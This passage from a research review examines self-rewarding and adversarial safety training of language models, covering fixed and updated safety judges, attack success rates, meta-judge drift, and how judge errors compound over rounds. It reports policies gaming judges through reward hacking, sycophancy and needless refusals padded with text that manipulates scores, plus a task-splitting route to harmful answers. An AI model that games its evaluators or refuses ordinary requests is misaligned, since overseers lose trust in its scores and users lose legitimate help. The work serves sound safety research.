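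A second comparison used 320 plain harmful requests, with no attacker. Before training, Qwen3Guard rated 25.0% of the responses harmful and GPT-4o rated 25.6% harmful. After training, the figures were 0.9% and 12.2%. Yu and colleagues think the judges differ after training because GPT-4o's graded scale can separate models that a yes/no classifier rates as uniformly safe. They note that the same gap appeared for Self-RedTeam and MAGIC. But those methods also trained against automated judges, so the gap would also appear if training mainly removed the harm that such judges detect. GPT-4o's results also depend on how the grading instructions are worded. In a different scoring set-up, it rated 40.5% of responses harmful before training and 6.2% after, still well above Qwen3Guard's 0.9%.

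Strong attacks also still succeeded often against the DACE model. The most effective automated attacker in the GPT-4o tests succeeded 42.8% of the time, compared with 75.0% against the original model. Attacks over several messages succeeded for 79.1% of harmful goals, down from 94.9%.

### The limits of a fixed judge

Self-RedTeam, Safety Self-Play and DACE all make the requests harder while keeping an external judge fixed. They provide good evidence that a policy can become safer this way, but no evidence that a model becomes better at judging harm, which is the other half of what Yuan and colleagues suggested. Even in the two systems with shared weights, the model only wrote requests and responses, and the researchers did not test whether it had become better at recognising harm.

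A fixed judge also limits which harms the attacker learns to find. Suppose that in Safety Self-Play a request draws a dangerous answer, which the judge mistakes for a safe one and scores 1. The attacker gets a reward of 0 and the defender gets 1, so training makes the attacker less likely to write such requests and the defender more likely to give such answers. If the judge instead scores a harmless answer 5, the attacker gets full reward and the defender learns to avoid that answer. More rounds do not correct these errors, because the attacker is still rewarded for drawing answers that the judge flags and gets no reward for finding harms that the judge consistently misses. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training may amplify a judge's biases.

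Using the model's own verdicts, as in the self-rewarding loop, could make this worse. The same model would write the attacks, answer them and decide which answers were harmful. If it did not know about a danger, it would miss it in all three roles. Developers could reduce the risk by having people read a sample of the responses the judge passed, including responses to requests the attacker had stopped using. The judge could then learn from any harmful responses they found. The researchers kept their judges fixed, but Liu and colleagues describe DuoGuard (2025) as training an attack generator and a safety classifier together, so that the classifier also has to handle harder requests.

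## Updating the judge and testing whether it catches harder cases

In the self-rewarding loop, the judge changes every round, so a later version might catch harms that a fixed judge would keep missing. How plausible this is depends on what makes a case hard.

### Three ways a case can be hard

Some users disguise their intent. They may ask for malware by giving the model a half-finished program to complete, or ask for a poison by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. The harm is obvious once the judge disregards the framing.

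In other cases, the harm is a small part of the response. An answer about losing weight may give sound advice on food for several paragraphs and then recommend a dangerously long fast. A judge whose scores are based on the general tone would pass it.

Some harm is visible only to a specialist. For example, an answer may suggest taking two common medicines that are dangerous together.

Better instruction following could help most with disguised intent. A model that more carefully follows instructions like those in *SDGO*, to look for harm in each part of a request, should detect more disguised requests, as long as it recognises the underlying harm. It might also catch more cases of subtle harm if the instructions list things the judge had been failing to check. Better instruction following would do little for specialist harm, because the judge lacks knowledge that has to come from another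 source, such as a pharmacist's labels or a reference book.

A request or response that an earlier judge passed counts as a hard case only if independent reviewers have labelled it harmful, because an attacker can earn a high score with a harmless request. In *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026), researchers rewarded an attacker solely for attacks that a safety evaluator judged successful. The reward kept rising while the attacker's requests gradually lost their harmful intent. One request was supposed to obtain a social security number but contained only rules for formatting the response, and the evaluator still scored it highly. Developers who collected such requests as hard cases without reviewing them would teach the next judge to treat formatting rules as dangerous.

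### A model that judges its own judgements

The original loop trains the model to answer requests, so any improvement in its judging is a by-product. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025, first released in 2024) trained the judging directly. Their model still answers requests and marks its answers, but it also acts as a meta-judge. In that role, it compares two of its own judgements of the same answer and decides which applies the marking instructions more accurately.

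The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct and fine-tuned it on judging examples from the earlier self-rewarding work. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 requests and judged every answer 11 times. For each request, the researchers picked the answer whose scores varied most, since the judge was least sure about it. The meta-judge then compared the judgements of that answer two at a time, up to 55 pairs, and saw each pair in both orders. The researchers used the results to calculate Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The highest-rated and lowest-rated judgements became a preference pair, and the researchers used DPO to train the model on these pairs and the usual pairs of answers.

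The model became better at answering, as its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4% over four rounds. Self-rewarding training without the meta-judge reached 35.5%. The evidence that the model became better at judging is much weaker. The table shows how often each judge agreed with human rankings of 580 responses to 190 requests.

| Training | Before round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
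|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the meta-judge | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| Without the meta-judge | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |

Both judges did best after the second round, and by the fourth neither agreed with people more often than before training. Some of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, but neither judge showed the steady improvement that Yuan and colleagues found over their two self-judged rounds. The meta-judge run included judge training only in its first two rounds, and in the last two the model trained only on pairs of answers.

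Wu and colleagues think agreement fell because the model's own responses had become unlike the human responses in the test. If so, the judge might still have been getting better at marking the model's responses. They compared the judges with GPT-4 on answers written by the original Llama 3, which are somewhat closer to those responses. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had ranked consistently, agreement rose from 51.5% to 57.4% with the meta-judge and to 53.0% without it. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so this is only weak evidence. In a second comparison, each judge chose its own best and worst answers and GPT-4 checked the order. After four rounds, the two judges scored almost the same, at 64.5% and 64.4%.

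The meta-judge deteriorated quickly. When two judgements gave different marks, it preferred the higher mark 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When the marks were equal, it chose whichever judgement came first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second. The judge's average mark rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The researchers say the meta-judge's preference for the first judgement hindered further improvement in the third round.

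The experiments did not test safety, but the drift towards high marks would be dangerous in a safety judge. If a high mark meant "safe", a meta-judge that nearly always preferred the judgement with the higher mark would train the judge to be lenient. The judge would then miss more harm, and the policy's scores would rise even if its answers stayed the same.

### Why later rounds teach less

Training can also slow down because the model's worst answers improve as the model does, so the two responses in a preference pair become too similar. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* measured this with Llama 3.1 8B, using GPT-4o mini to score the responses that the model had chosen and rejected. Over four rounds of standard self-rewarding training, the gap between the two scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size.

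The effect on DPO follows from the size of its update. For a better response *y<sub>w</sub>* and a worse one *y<sub>l</sub>*, the update is proportional to

$$\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big)$$

The first factor lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair (*r̂* is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss). The second factor is the change that would make *y<sub>w</sub>* more likely minus the change that would make *y<sub>l</sub>* more likely. If the responses are nearly the same, these changes nearly cancel. The researchers prove that the difference between the two changes cannot exceed a multiple of the distance between the model's internal representations of the responses.

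Improvement slowed but did not stop within four rounds. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 11.0% to 15.7%, 17.1% and then 19.7%. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests, its score rose from 6.7 to 9.4 over three rounds and then fell to 8.8, a drop within the margin of error.

The researchers restored the contrast by taking the worse response in a pair from the starting model whenever it scored lower than the current model's worst. They also trained a temporary model one step ahead and used its best response if it scored higher than the current model's best. This gave a 29.4% win rate after two rounds, which took about as much computation as four ordinary rounds. A safety loop could use the first part of the method to keep the starting model's harmful answers available as bad examples after the current model had stopped producing them. But a judge that mistakes one of those answers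 for a safe one would still mark it as the better response in a pair.

The quality of the judge mattered even with the contrast restored. The researchers replaced the model's own verdicts with those of Auto-J, a separate evaluator. Auto-J's 6-billion-parameter version gave roughly the same results as self-judging, and its 13-billion-parameter version gave clearly better ones.

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) judged responses with a score already implicit in any DPO-trained model, rather than with a written verdict. The score is the log-ratio *h* in the DPO loss, which is high when training has made a response more likely. In each round, the researchers scored new responses by comparing the latest model with its predecessor, so the judge changed whenever the policy did. Their method, DICE, raised the length-adjusted win rate on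 AlpacaEval 2 by 8 to 9 points for two models.

Chen and colleagues added a length penalty to the implied score because it favoured long responses so strongly that the preferred ones averaged 1,031 characters more than the rejected ones. They also expected the model to forget some of what it had learned from the original preference data, so they mixed part of that data into every round. A safety loop could reuse human verdicts about harm in the same way. This would help the judge retain what it has learned, but it would not cover harms missing from the original labels.

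### Labels that do not come from the judge

Updating a judge on its own rankings has an obvious weakness. A reward model usually learns from pairs by reducing

$$-\log\sigma\big(J(x,y^+)-J(x,y^-)\big)$$

where *J* is its score, *y*<sup>+</sup> the response labelled better and *y*<sup>−</sup> the response labelled worse. Suppose it wrongly gives the worse of two answers a score of 2 and the better one a score of 1. If the label comes from the judge's own scores, training pushes the 2 up and the 1 down, and the mistake becomes firmer. If a correct label comes from elsewhere, training pushes the scores the other way, and about 2.7 times as hard, because the loss penalises a wrong order more than it rewards a right one.

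In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) looked for labels that don't depend on the judge or on people. In their system, a Challenger model writes tasks, a Solver model answers them, and a Judge model scores the answers. The Challenger gets a higher reward when the Solver's average score is low and a penalty for repeating itself. The researchers train the Solver on the tasks where its scores vary most. Then they update the Judge with pairs of responses whose ranking they infer from how the responses were produced.

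Half of these pairs contain the Solver's and the Challenger's answers to the same task. The researchers label the Solver's answer as the better one because the Solver has been trained to answer tasks, while the Challenger has been trained only to write them.

For the other half, the Challenger divides a task into three to five smaller ones, the Solver answers each, and the Challenger combines the results. The researchers label the combined answer as better than the Solver's single-attempt answer, on the assumption that smaller tasks are easier to get right. These pairs are meant to teach the Judge to recognise answers that are better than those the Solver can yet produce directly.

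Neither assumption always holds. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the two answers in every pair, in both orders, and left out ties. No person checked the labels.

| Label | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's answer better than Challenger's | Right 87.9% of the time | Falls to about 66% |
| Combined answer better than single attempt | Right 21.1% of the time | Above 50% from round 4, then about 70% to 80% |

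Chu and colleagues attribute the fall to harder tasks, on which both models write poor answers and the difference between them is small. They also argue that one set of pairs is reliable early and the other late, so the Judge always has a usable signal. This overstates the signal in the first round. The Judge trained on equal numbers of pairs from each set, so only about 55% of its labels were right, barely better than chance. By the late rounds, the figure was around 70%.

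Even so, updating the Judge helped. With 4-billion-parameter policies, the full system improved through all ten rounds, while a version with a frozen Judge kept up for about three rounds and then levelled off. Two earlier methods without a trained judge peaked after two rounds. The Judge's first labels were poor, which probably explains why updating it gave no early advantage.

The researchers attribute the levelling off to a limit of the frozen Judge, whose scores no longer separate good answers from bad ones once the Solver's answers differ only in ways the Judge cannot detect. Their experiment with a smaller Judge complicates this explanation. In the table, the tasks with known answers are mostly mathematics and general reasoning. Other language models marked the open-ended tasks.

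| Judge | Tasks with known answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, frozen | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| 8 billion parameters, updated | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| 3 billion parameters, frozen | 52.1 | 19.6 |
| 3 billion parameters, updated | 52.6 | 22.3 |

Updating improved both Judges on both groups of tasks. But on open-ended tasks, the smaller frozen Judge gave better results than the larger one. If the frozen Judge's ability limited the results, the smaller one should have done worse, assuming it is the weaker judge. The Solver may instead have learned to exploit particular preferences of the larger Judge, and an update could help by changing those preferences. The gains from known answers, at least, are hard to explain by the evaluator's preferences.

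A better test of Yuan and colleagues' suggestion is whether the Judge itself improved. Chu and colleagues ran every version of the Judge on RM-Bench, a public set of response pairs in which the better response is known. Average accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. Most of the gain came from pairs in which the better response is written plainly and the worse one elaborately, where accuracy rose from 85.08% to 89.85%. When the better response was also the more elaborate one, accuracy fell slightly, from 97.40% to 96.66%. The Judge's choices had come to depend less on polish, which could help it detect a harmful detail in a well-written answer.

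On the safety pairs, however, the Judge's accuracy started at 98.69% and rose by 0.10 points. Even a perfect judge could have gained only 1.31 points, so the test could not show whether updating helps the Judge recognize harm. It does show that ten rounds of updates on other subjects did not make the Judge less accurate on easy safety pairs.

*J-Zero* also differs considerably from the self-rewarding loop. Its Judge is a separate Skywork reward model, trained on a large collection of preference data before the experiment began. The Judge shares no weights with the policy and does not write reasons for its judgements. The researchers leave using one model for all three roles to future work.

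### Making such labels for safety

The pairs in *J-Zero* would need changing before they could train a safety judge. The Solver is trained to give better answers than the Challenger, but this does not make its answers safer. Combining the answers to smaller tasks could be harmful. If the task were to make a weapon, the Solver might refuse it but answer five innocent-looking parts of it. The combined answer would then be the most dangerous one, and the Judge would still be trained to prefer it.

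Dividing the judging would be safer than dividing the task. A judge could check each step of a response separately, asking what it enables and whether the policy allows it, and developers could then train the judge to reach the combined verdict in a single attempt. Mu and colleagues found that language models classify more accurately when questions are narrow, so the combined verdict should often be better than a single-attempt one, particularly for subtle harm. Developers would have to check this, since the comparable assumption in *J-Zero* was wrong nearly four times out of five in the first round.

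Developers can also write pairs of answers so that they know in advance which is worse. They could take a safe answer about weight loss, insert a dangerous fast, and label the altered version worse. A pharmacist could supply pairs of medicines that interact and pairs that do not. Each altered answer would come with a nearly identical safe one, so the judge could not learn to flag the whole subject. These labels would not depend on the judge's existing judgements, and the pharmacist's would add knowledge that the model might lack. However, harm inserted on purpose may be easier to spot than harm that a model produces by itself.

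### Did SDGO's judge improve?

The best evidence on how training in rounds affects a model's recognition of harm comes from *SDGO*, in which a model trained on its own verdicts for three rounds. The study does not list recognition rates before and after training, but readers can calculate them from three figures in its tables: the attack success rate, the share of requests that the model labelled harmful but answered harmfully, and the share that it labelled harmless but answered safely.

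On the first test set, the original Qwen answered unsafely 81% of the time and safely 19% of the time. In 62% of cases it recognised the harm but still answered unsafely, and in 6% it answered safely without recognising the harm. It therefore recognised the harm and answered safely in 13% of cases (19% − 6%), which gives a total recognition rate of 75% (13% + 62%). The same calculation gives the other figures.

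| Model and test set | Original | Trained with SDGO | Trained on Claude's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first set | 72% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, first set | 75% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second set | 81% | 100% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, second set | 65% | 95% | 96% |

These rates are approximate because they come from rounded percentages. On the second set, the study's overall attack success rate averages four attacks equally, although two had 100 requests and two had 50. Weighting them by number of requests would lower the original rates to about 73% for Llama and 57% for Qwen, which makes the improvement larger. Readers could confirm the exact figures in *SDGO*'s plots, which show every combination of label and behaviour.

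After training, the models recognised nearly all of the harmful requests, even though most were disguised, which seems to fit what Yuan and colleagues predicted. But models that learned only from Claude's responses, with no judging, improved almost as much or slightly more (last column), except for Llama on the second set. This weakens the case for self-judging. Safety training of either sort seems to make a model more likely to label such requests harmful.

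It is also unclear how much of the change comes from better recognition. These test sets contained only harmful requests, so a model that called more requests harmful, whether or not they were, would also score higher. When the researchers put examples of refusals in Llama's prompt, it reached 100% on the first set without any training, but its refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose from 6% to 18%. SDGO raised those refusals only to 10%, which suggests that it did not make the model treat every request as harmful. However, refusing is a different task from labelling, and the study does not report how often the model labelled harmless requests as harmful.

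When the original Qwen trained only on Claude's labels for harmful requests, its recognition rate on the second set rose from 65% to 76%, well short of 95%. Practising the word "harmful" was therefore not enough to produce the whole effect.

All these figures concern requests, but a safety judge in the training loop also has to assess responses. A model may recognise a dangerous question and still miss a dangerous sentence in the answer. The tests did not measure whether models detect subtle harm in responses, and they were not designed to find specialist harm.

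### Comparing judges from every round

A decisive test would give the judges from all rounds the same hard cases. *FORK* (2026) reports a similar test of a guardrail, a safeguard between a model and an attacker. Researchers updated the attacker and the guardrail in turn, four times each, and then ran every attacker against every guardrail. Averaged over the attackers, the attack success rate fell from 51.0% with the original guardrail to 36.5% after its first update and 32.7% after its second. Completion of harmless tasks during the attacks rose from 58.1% to 64.1%, which suggests that the guardrail was not just blocking more.

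Most of the gain came early, and later versions sometimes did worse. The second attacker succeeded 31.2% of the time against the guardrail's second update, but at least 39.1% of the time against its third. The test used 65 pairs, all from training, so the difference is only about five cases. The researchers therefore present the results as a description of training, not an estimate of how the guardrail would do against new attacks.

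A version of this test for a self-rewarding judge could work as follows:

1. Before training, collect requests and responses from several models, and keep those that an older judge, outside the series, passed as safe.
2. Have at least two people label each one without seeing any judge's verdict. Give specialist cases to people with the relevant training. Keep the cases that they agree are harmful.
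3. Match every hard case with a harmless one in the same format and on the same subject. A malware request disguised as unfinished code, for example, needs a harmless piece of unfinished code beside it.
4. Keep the whole set out of training, including the examples that the model sees when it writes new requests.
5. Save the model before the first round and after each one. Have every version judge every case with the same instructions, settings and number of repeated judgements.

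Using an older judge in the first step prevents a misleading result. Suppose the developers instead selected cases that the first judge in the series had missed. That judge would start with a score of zero, and any later one would seem to have improved. Running the first judge again would not solve the problem. If it catches each of 100 borderline cases half the time, it will miss about 50 on the first run and then catch about 25 of those on the second, even though it has not changed.

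Suppose the first judge catches 60 of 100 hard cases and the third catches 72. The totals hide what happened to individual cases:

| | Third judge catches | Third judge misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge catches | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| First judge misses | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The third judge caught 20 cases that the first had missed and missed 8 that the first had caught. McNemar's test uses only these 28 cases, which would split about evenly if the judges were equally good:

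$$\chi^2=\frac{(20-8)^2}{20+8}=5.14$$

A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.02), or about 4% by an exact calculation. The evidence would be weaker if the third judge had gained 30 cases and lost 18, because it would still catch 72 but *p* would be about 0.08. Developers therefore need to keep every verdict, not just the totals. They should also read the lost cases. Eight unrelated losses may be noise, but if all eight were about self-harm, that would mean the judge had become worse at something important.

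The improvement counts only if false alarms do not rise. Suppose the first judge flags 10 of the 100 matched harmless cases. If its scores for harmful and harmless cases follow two bell curves of equal width, it could reach 72 catches just by lowering its threshold for flagging, but its false alarms would rise to about 17. A third judge with 72 catches would therefore be better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones if it had 10 false alarms, but not if it had 17.

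A hundred harmless cases are too few to rule out such a rise in false alarms. If four became false alarms and four others stopped being so, the net change would be zero, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. With 1,000 cases and the same rates, the margin would be about 1.8 points. Developers should decide before the test how large a rise they would accept and collect enough harmless cases to detect it.

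Developers should also report results separately for disguised intent, subtle harm and specialist harm, with at least 100 hard cases for each. A gain on disguised requests alone would support a modest version of the suggestion, that self-judging helps a model apply what it already knows. A gain on specialist cases would be more surprising, because the loop supplies no new facts. Developers should first check whether the judge had started flagging more medical or chemistry requests in general. If a test large enough to detect a gain found none in any category, that would be strong evidence against the suggestion.

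Developers would need a second series of models for comparison before crediting an improvement to self-judging. These models would start from the same point and train for as long on the same requests, but with responses or verdicts from another source. The models trained on Claude's responses in *SDGO* were close to such a series, and their recognition of harmful requests rose by about as much as that of the self-judging models.

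## How a judge's errors build up over rounds

A judge that makes the same mistake every time does more damage than one that makes random mistakes. Training makes the policy produce more of the responses that the judge wrongly favours, and the next round starts from that policy.

### Choosing the best-scored response

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute worked out the conditions under which choosing the highest-scored of several responses makes a model behave worse. Their result covers any kind of misbehaviour, including harmful answers.

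For a given request, η(*s*) is the share of the model's possible responses with score *s* that are harmful. If η never falls as the score rises, the best-scored response is at least as likely to be harmful as one picked at random, and sampling more responses can only raise the risk or leave it unchanged. If η never rises with the score, picking the best-scored response can only lower the risk or leave it unchanged, as can sampling more responses.

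The proof relies on the fact that the highest of *k* scores tends to be higher than a single score. It stays at or below a value *t* only if all *k* scores do, which has probability *P*(*S* ≤ *t*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of choosing a harmful response is the average of η at that highest score:

$$P(\text{chosen response is harmful})=\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(S_{\max})\big]$$

Suppose one response in five is unsafe, and a judge picks one response from a sample of four. A judge that always prefers unsafe responses will pick one if the sample contains any, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A judge that always prefers safe responses will pick an unsafe one only if all four are unsafe, which has a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

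| Judge | One response | Four responses | Sixteen responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers unsafe responses | 20% | 59% | 97% |
| Cannot tell the difference | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Always rejects unsafe responses | 20% | 0.16% | Almost 0% |

The self-rewarding loop also uses the lowest-scored response, as the worse one in each preference pair, and the result applies in reverse to that choice. The first judge in the table would tend to pick unsafe responses as the better ones and safe responses as the worse ones, so both choices would push the policy toward unsafe responses.

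Most real judges would be right about some requests and wrong about others. Suppose a judge always rejects unsafe responses on 95% of requests but always prefers them on the other 5%, perhaps because it misclassifies one type of harm. Suppose also that after each round, the policy gives unsafe responses exactly as often as the judge chose them from four samples during that round.

| Share of responses that are unsafe | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
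|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the judge gets right | 20% | 0.16% | 0% | 0% |
| Requests the judge gets wrong | 20% | 59% | 97% | 100% |
| All requests | 20% | 3.1% | 4.9% | 5.0% |

The first round appears successful because overall harm falls by more than four-fifths. Later rounds undo some of that gain, and the policy ends up responding unsafely to every request of the type the judge misunderstands. The judge's scores would rise throughout. Real training changes a policy less in each round, so the same process would take longer.

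### An experiment with misaligned models

Africa and Mani also ran a large experiment. They first fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to misbehave in one of four ways:

- Reward hacking, such as writing code that passes only the known tests.
- Emergent misalignment, in which training on risky financial advice leads to harmful answers on other subjects.
- Sycophancy, in this case confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.
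- Reliance on a spurious correlation, in this case treating any mention of a restaurant's ambiance as a sign of a good review.

They then trained each model further with one of seven methods that make a model's responses more consistent, and compared its behaviour before and after. In five of these, the model writes new training answers, for example by revising a draft or by keeping the most probable of three attempts. The other two train the model to react to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without the cue. The experiment had 602 runs.

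The second column of figures in the table comes from the study's run counts and excludes the two cue-based methods. The last two columns give the average change, in percentage points, for the self-rewarding method and for a control, described below, in which the model trained on its own answers without scoring them.

| Misbehaviour | Runs in which it fell, all methods | Runs in which it fell, five methods | Change, self-rewarding | Change, control |
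|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | 53% | −1.5 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 64% | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | 50% | −2.7 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | 25% | +6.0 | −0.7 |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment mostly fell, while sycophancy mostly rose. But much of the fall in reward hacking came from the two cue-based methods. These also left the models scoring 26% and 28% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. Models that have lost so much general ability may also be less able to hack rewards. With the other five methods, reward hacking fell in only slightly more than half the runs. It rose in all ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, by an average of 23 points.

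Africa and Mani think that this kind of training reinforces behaviour that stays the same across prompts and attempts, and weakens behaviour that varies. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of agreement and praise, whereas reward hacking took many forms. Larger models may cheat more consistently, which would explain the reversal, although the researchers had few runs at that size. If they are right, a harmful habit that a model shows reliably is harder to remove by self-training than an occasional lapse.

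Earlier training also matters. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but fell by 0.2 points in the version that Meta had already trained to follow instructions and human preferences. A self-rewarding loop that starts with a model trained this way may therefore be less likely to increase sycophancy.

The most relevant result for safety is on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures how far a model complies with harmful requests. The average score rose from 0.003 before the consistency training to 0.113 afterwards, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. (One passage in the study's appendix treats higher scores as safer, but the main text and the figure caption say that lower is safer.) The final average is low on a scale from 0 to 1, and part of the increase may reflect a recovery in the models' ability to answer at all, since the first stage had trained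 some of them on little except arithmetic or restaurant reviews. Even so, a rise in almost every run is a good reason to test for harmful compliance after such training.

### Why selection was not the main cause

The selection result does not explain most of these changes. When Africa and Mani plotted misbehaviour against score, most of the curves were nearly flat, so choosing higher-scored responses should have made little difference to misbehaviour. In a separate test with the self-rewarding method, reward hacking fell by 22% when the model wrote one response per request, leaving nothing to select from, and did not fall when it wrote eight.

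The control supports the same conclusion. The model wrote a single answer to each request, always taking the most probable next token, and then trained on those answers without scoring or selecting them. This reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment about as well as many of the other methods. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause of the reduction was a general shift in the training text. A model's own answers differ in style and content from the examples that taught it to misbehave, regardless of which answers it keeps.

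Sycophancy may be an exception, because it hardly changed on average in the control but rose with most of the methods that score, select or revise answers. The evidence is fairly weak, since only one method differed from the control by a statistically significant amount in direct comparisons, and it was not the self-rewarding one.

That method also differs from the loop of Yuan and colleagues because it uses no preference pairs and runs for only one round. The model writes one answer, scores it from 0 to 5, and puts the score in front of the answer. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to reproduce the score and the answer together, whether the score is high or low, so nothing makes the low-scoring answers less likely. The experiment shows that training a model on its own outputs can change its safety in unintended ways, but it doesn't show how errors build up in the original loop.

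### What the theory guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* concludes, much more optimistically, that repeated rounds can overcome a poor starting model when the model is rewarded with the log-probability of its own responses.

The main theorem is about the response to which the model gives the highest probability. After *T* rounds with *n* training examples each, it limits the share of requests for which that probability is still 1 − δ or lower. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

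$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{nc}}+\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}$$

The number κ<sub>0</sub> is the average of 1 divided by the probabilities of the starting model's likeliest responses, so it is large when those probabilities are low. *c* is the lowest probability that the model gives to its likeliest response for any request in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the likeliest response and the runner-up. The theorem assumes that *c* and γ are above zero, that the penalty for moving away from the previous model is small, and that the type of model in use can represent the best solution to the training problem.

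Only the second term depends on the starting model, and it shrinks with every round, so an unsure starting model matters less and less. With 10,000 examples per round and *c* = 0.01, each additional round divides the term by about 3.3.

The assumption about *c* is hard to meet for long answers. If a model gives each token of its most likely answer a probability of 0.9, a 200-token answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Ignoring the constants, each round would then need more than a billion examples to bring the limit below 100%.

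The theorem does not refer to harm, or to any standard outside the model, which is a bigger problem for safety. Suppose a model has two possible answers to a dangerous request, a harmful one with a probability of 60% and a refusal with 40%. If the penalty for moving away from the previous model has a weight of 1, the best solution in each round squares the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. Over three rounds, the harmful answer rises from 60% to 69%, 84% and then 96%. If it had started at 40%, it would have fallen to 31%, 16% and then 4%. The model becomes more certain in both cases, consistent with the theorem, even though in the first case it becomes more likely to give the harmful answer.

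*Why Self-Rewarding Works* acknowledges that the early rounds do not aim to fit "an external true preference". It also describes the process as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, which goes further than the proof. The effect of the starting model's lack of confidence fades, but its preference for a harmful answer can remain and grow stronger. The theorem would apply to harm only with the added assumption that the model's most likely response is usually safe. This may hold for a model with good safety training, as in the experiments by Shen and colleagues, but it has to be tested on the model in question.

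*Position* (2026) argues for training models to be consistent, but accepts that consistent behaviour does not guarantee honesty. It adds that consistent models should be easier to oversee. This is reasonable, because a fault that appears every time is easier to find, though someone has to look for it using a standard other than the model's own.

In mathematics, researchers have seen a model become more consistent and less accurate at the same time. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 solutions to each problem, and rewarded the solutions that reached the most common answer. With two sets of training problems, this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. With a third, harder set, accuracy on separate test problems peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model's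 reward suddenly jumped.

By then, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earned the highest possible reward because 32 identical answers always agree. A safety judge that rewarded only agreement could similarly train a model to give one stock reply to every request.

### Gaming the judge

Even without any training, a policy can also raise its scores by learning what misleads the judge. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 acted as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay and suggested improvements, the author rewrote it, and they repeated this five times. Three people also graded each version, using the same criteria but without seeing the others.

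The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell for the last version. When the same model judged each essay without the earlier versions and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear when the author and judge saw the same amount of the history, and it grew when they shared more of it. When one saw more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that an author and judge based on the same model misread the criteria in the same way, and that a shared context encourages this.

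The effect was weaker in GPT-4, and both models are now old. The result is another reason to judge each response in a new conversation, but a policy can still learn, over many training steps, which responses mislead the judge.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied this with newer models. They treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard for correct judgement and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores. They then used GRPO to train policies on the smaller judges' scores, and had the large model score the trained policies' responses.

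When the small judges gave a score without reasoning first, the policies' scores from the training judge kept rising while their scores from the large model began to fall, which is the usual sign of gaming. With judges that reasoned first, the policies learned to refuse ordinary requests and to add text that led the judges to rate refusing as right. The large model's scores rose too, which looked like real improvement, and the researchers found the problem when they read the responses.

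The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard V2, a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much stronger model. The small judges' instructions already included a rule against responses that try to manipulate the score.

This is especially worrying for safety training, because a careless safety judge might reward a needless refusal that comes with a convincing explanation. The study also shows the limits of testing a judge in advance. After training, judges with and without reasoning agreed with the large model to a similar degree on a fixed test set, but they produced very different policies.

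### Signs to watch for

Before training, developers can check the slope in the selection result by collecting several responses to each of a set of requests, scoring them with the judge, and having people label them for harm. If the higher-scored responses to a request are more often harmful, choosing the best-scored ones will make harmful responses more common.

The comparison has to be between responses to the same request. Suppose the judge gives high scores to nearly all answers to harmless requests, and few of those answers contain any harm. In the pooled data, high scores would be associated with less harm, even if the judge preferred the harmful answers to every dangerous request. A flat or falling curve also doesn't guarantee safety, since the models in Africa and Mani's experiment changed considerably when the curves were flat.

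During training, the clearest sign is a judge's score that keeps rising while an independent measure stays the same or gets worse. Two cheaper signs can prompt a closer look:

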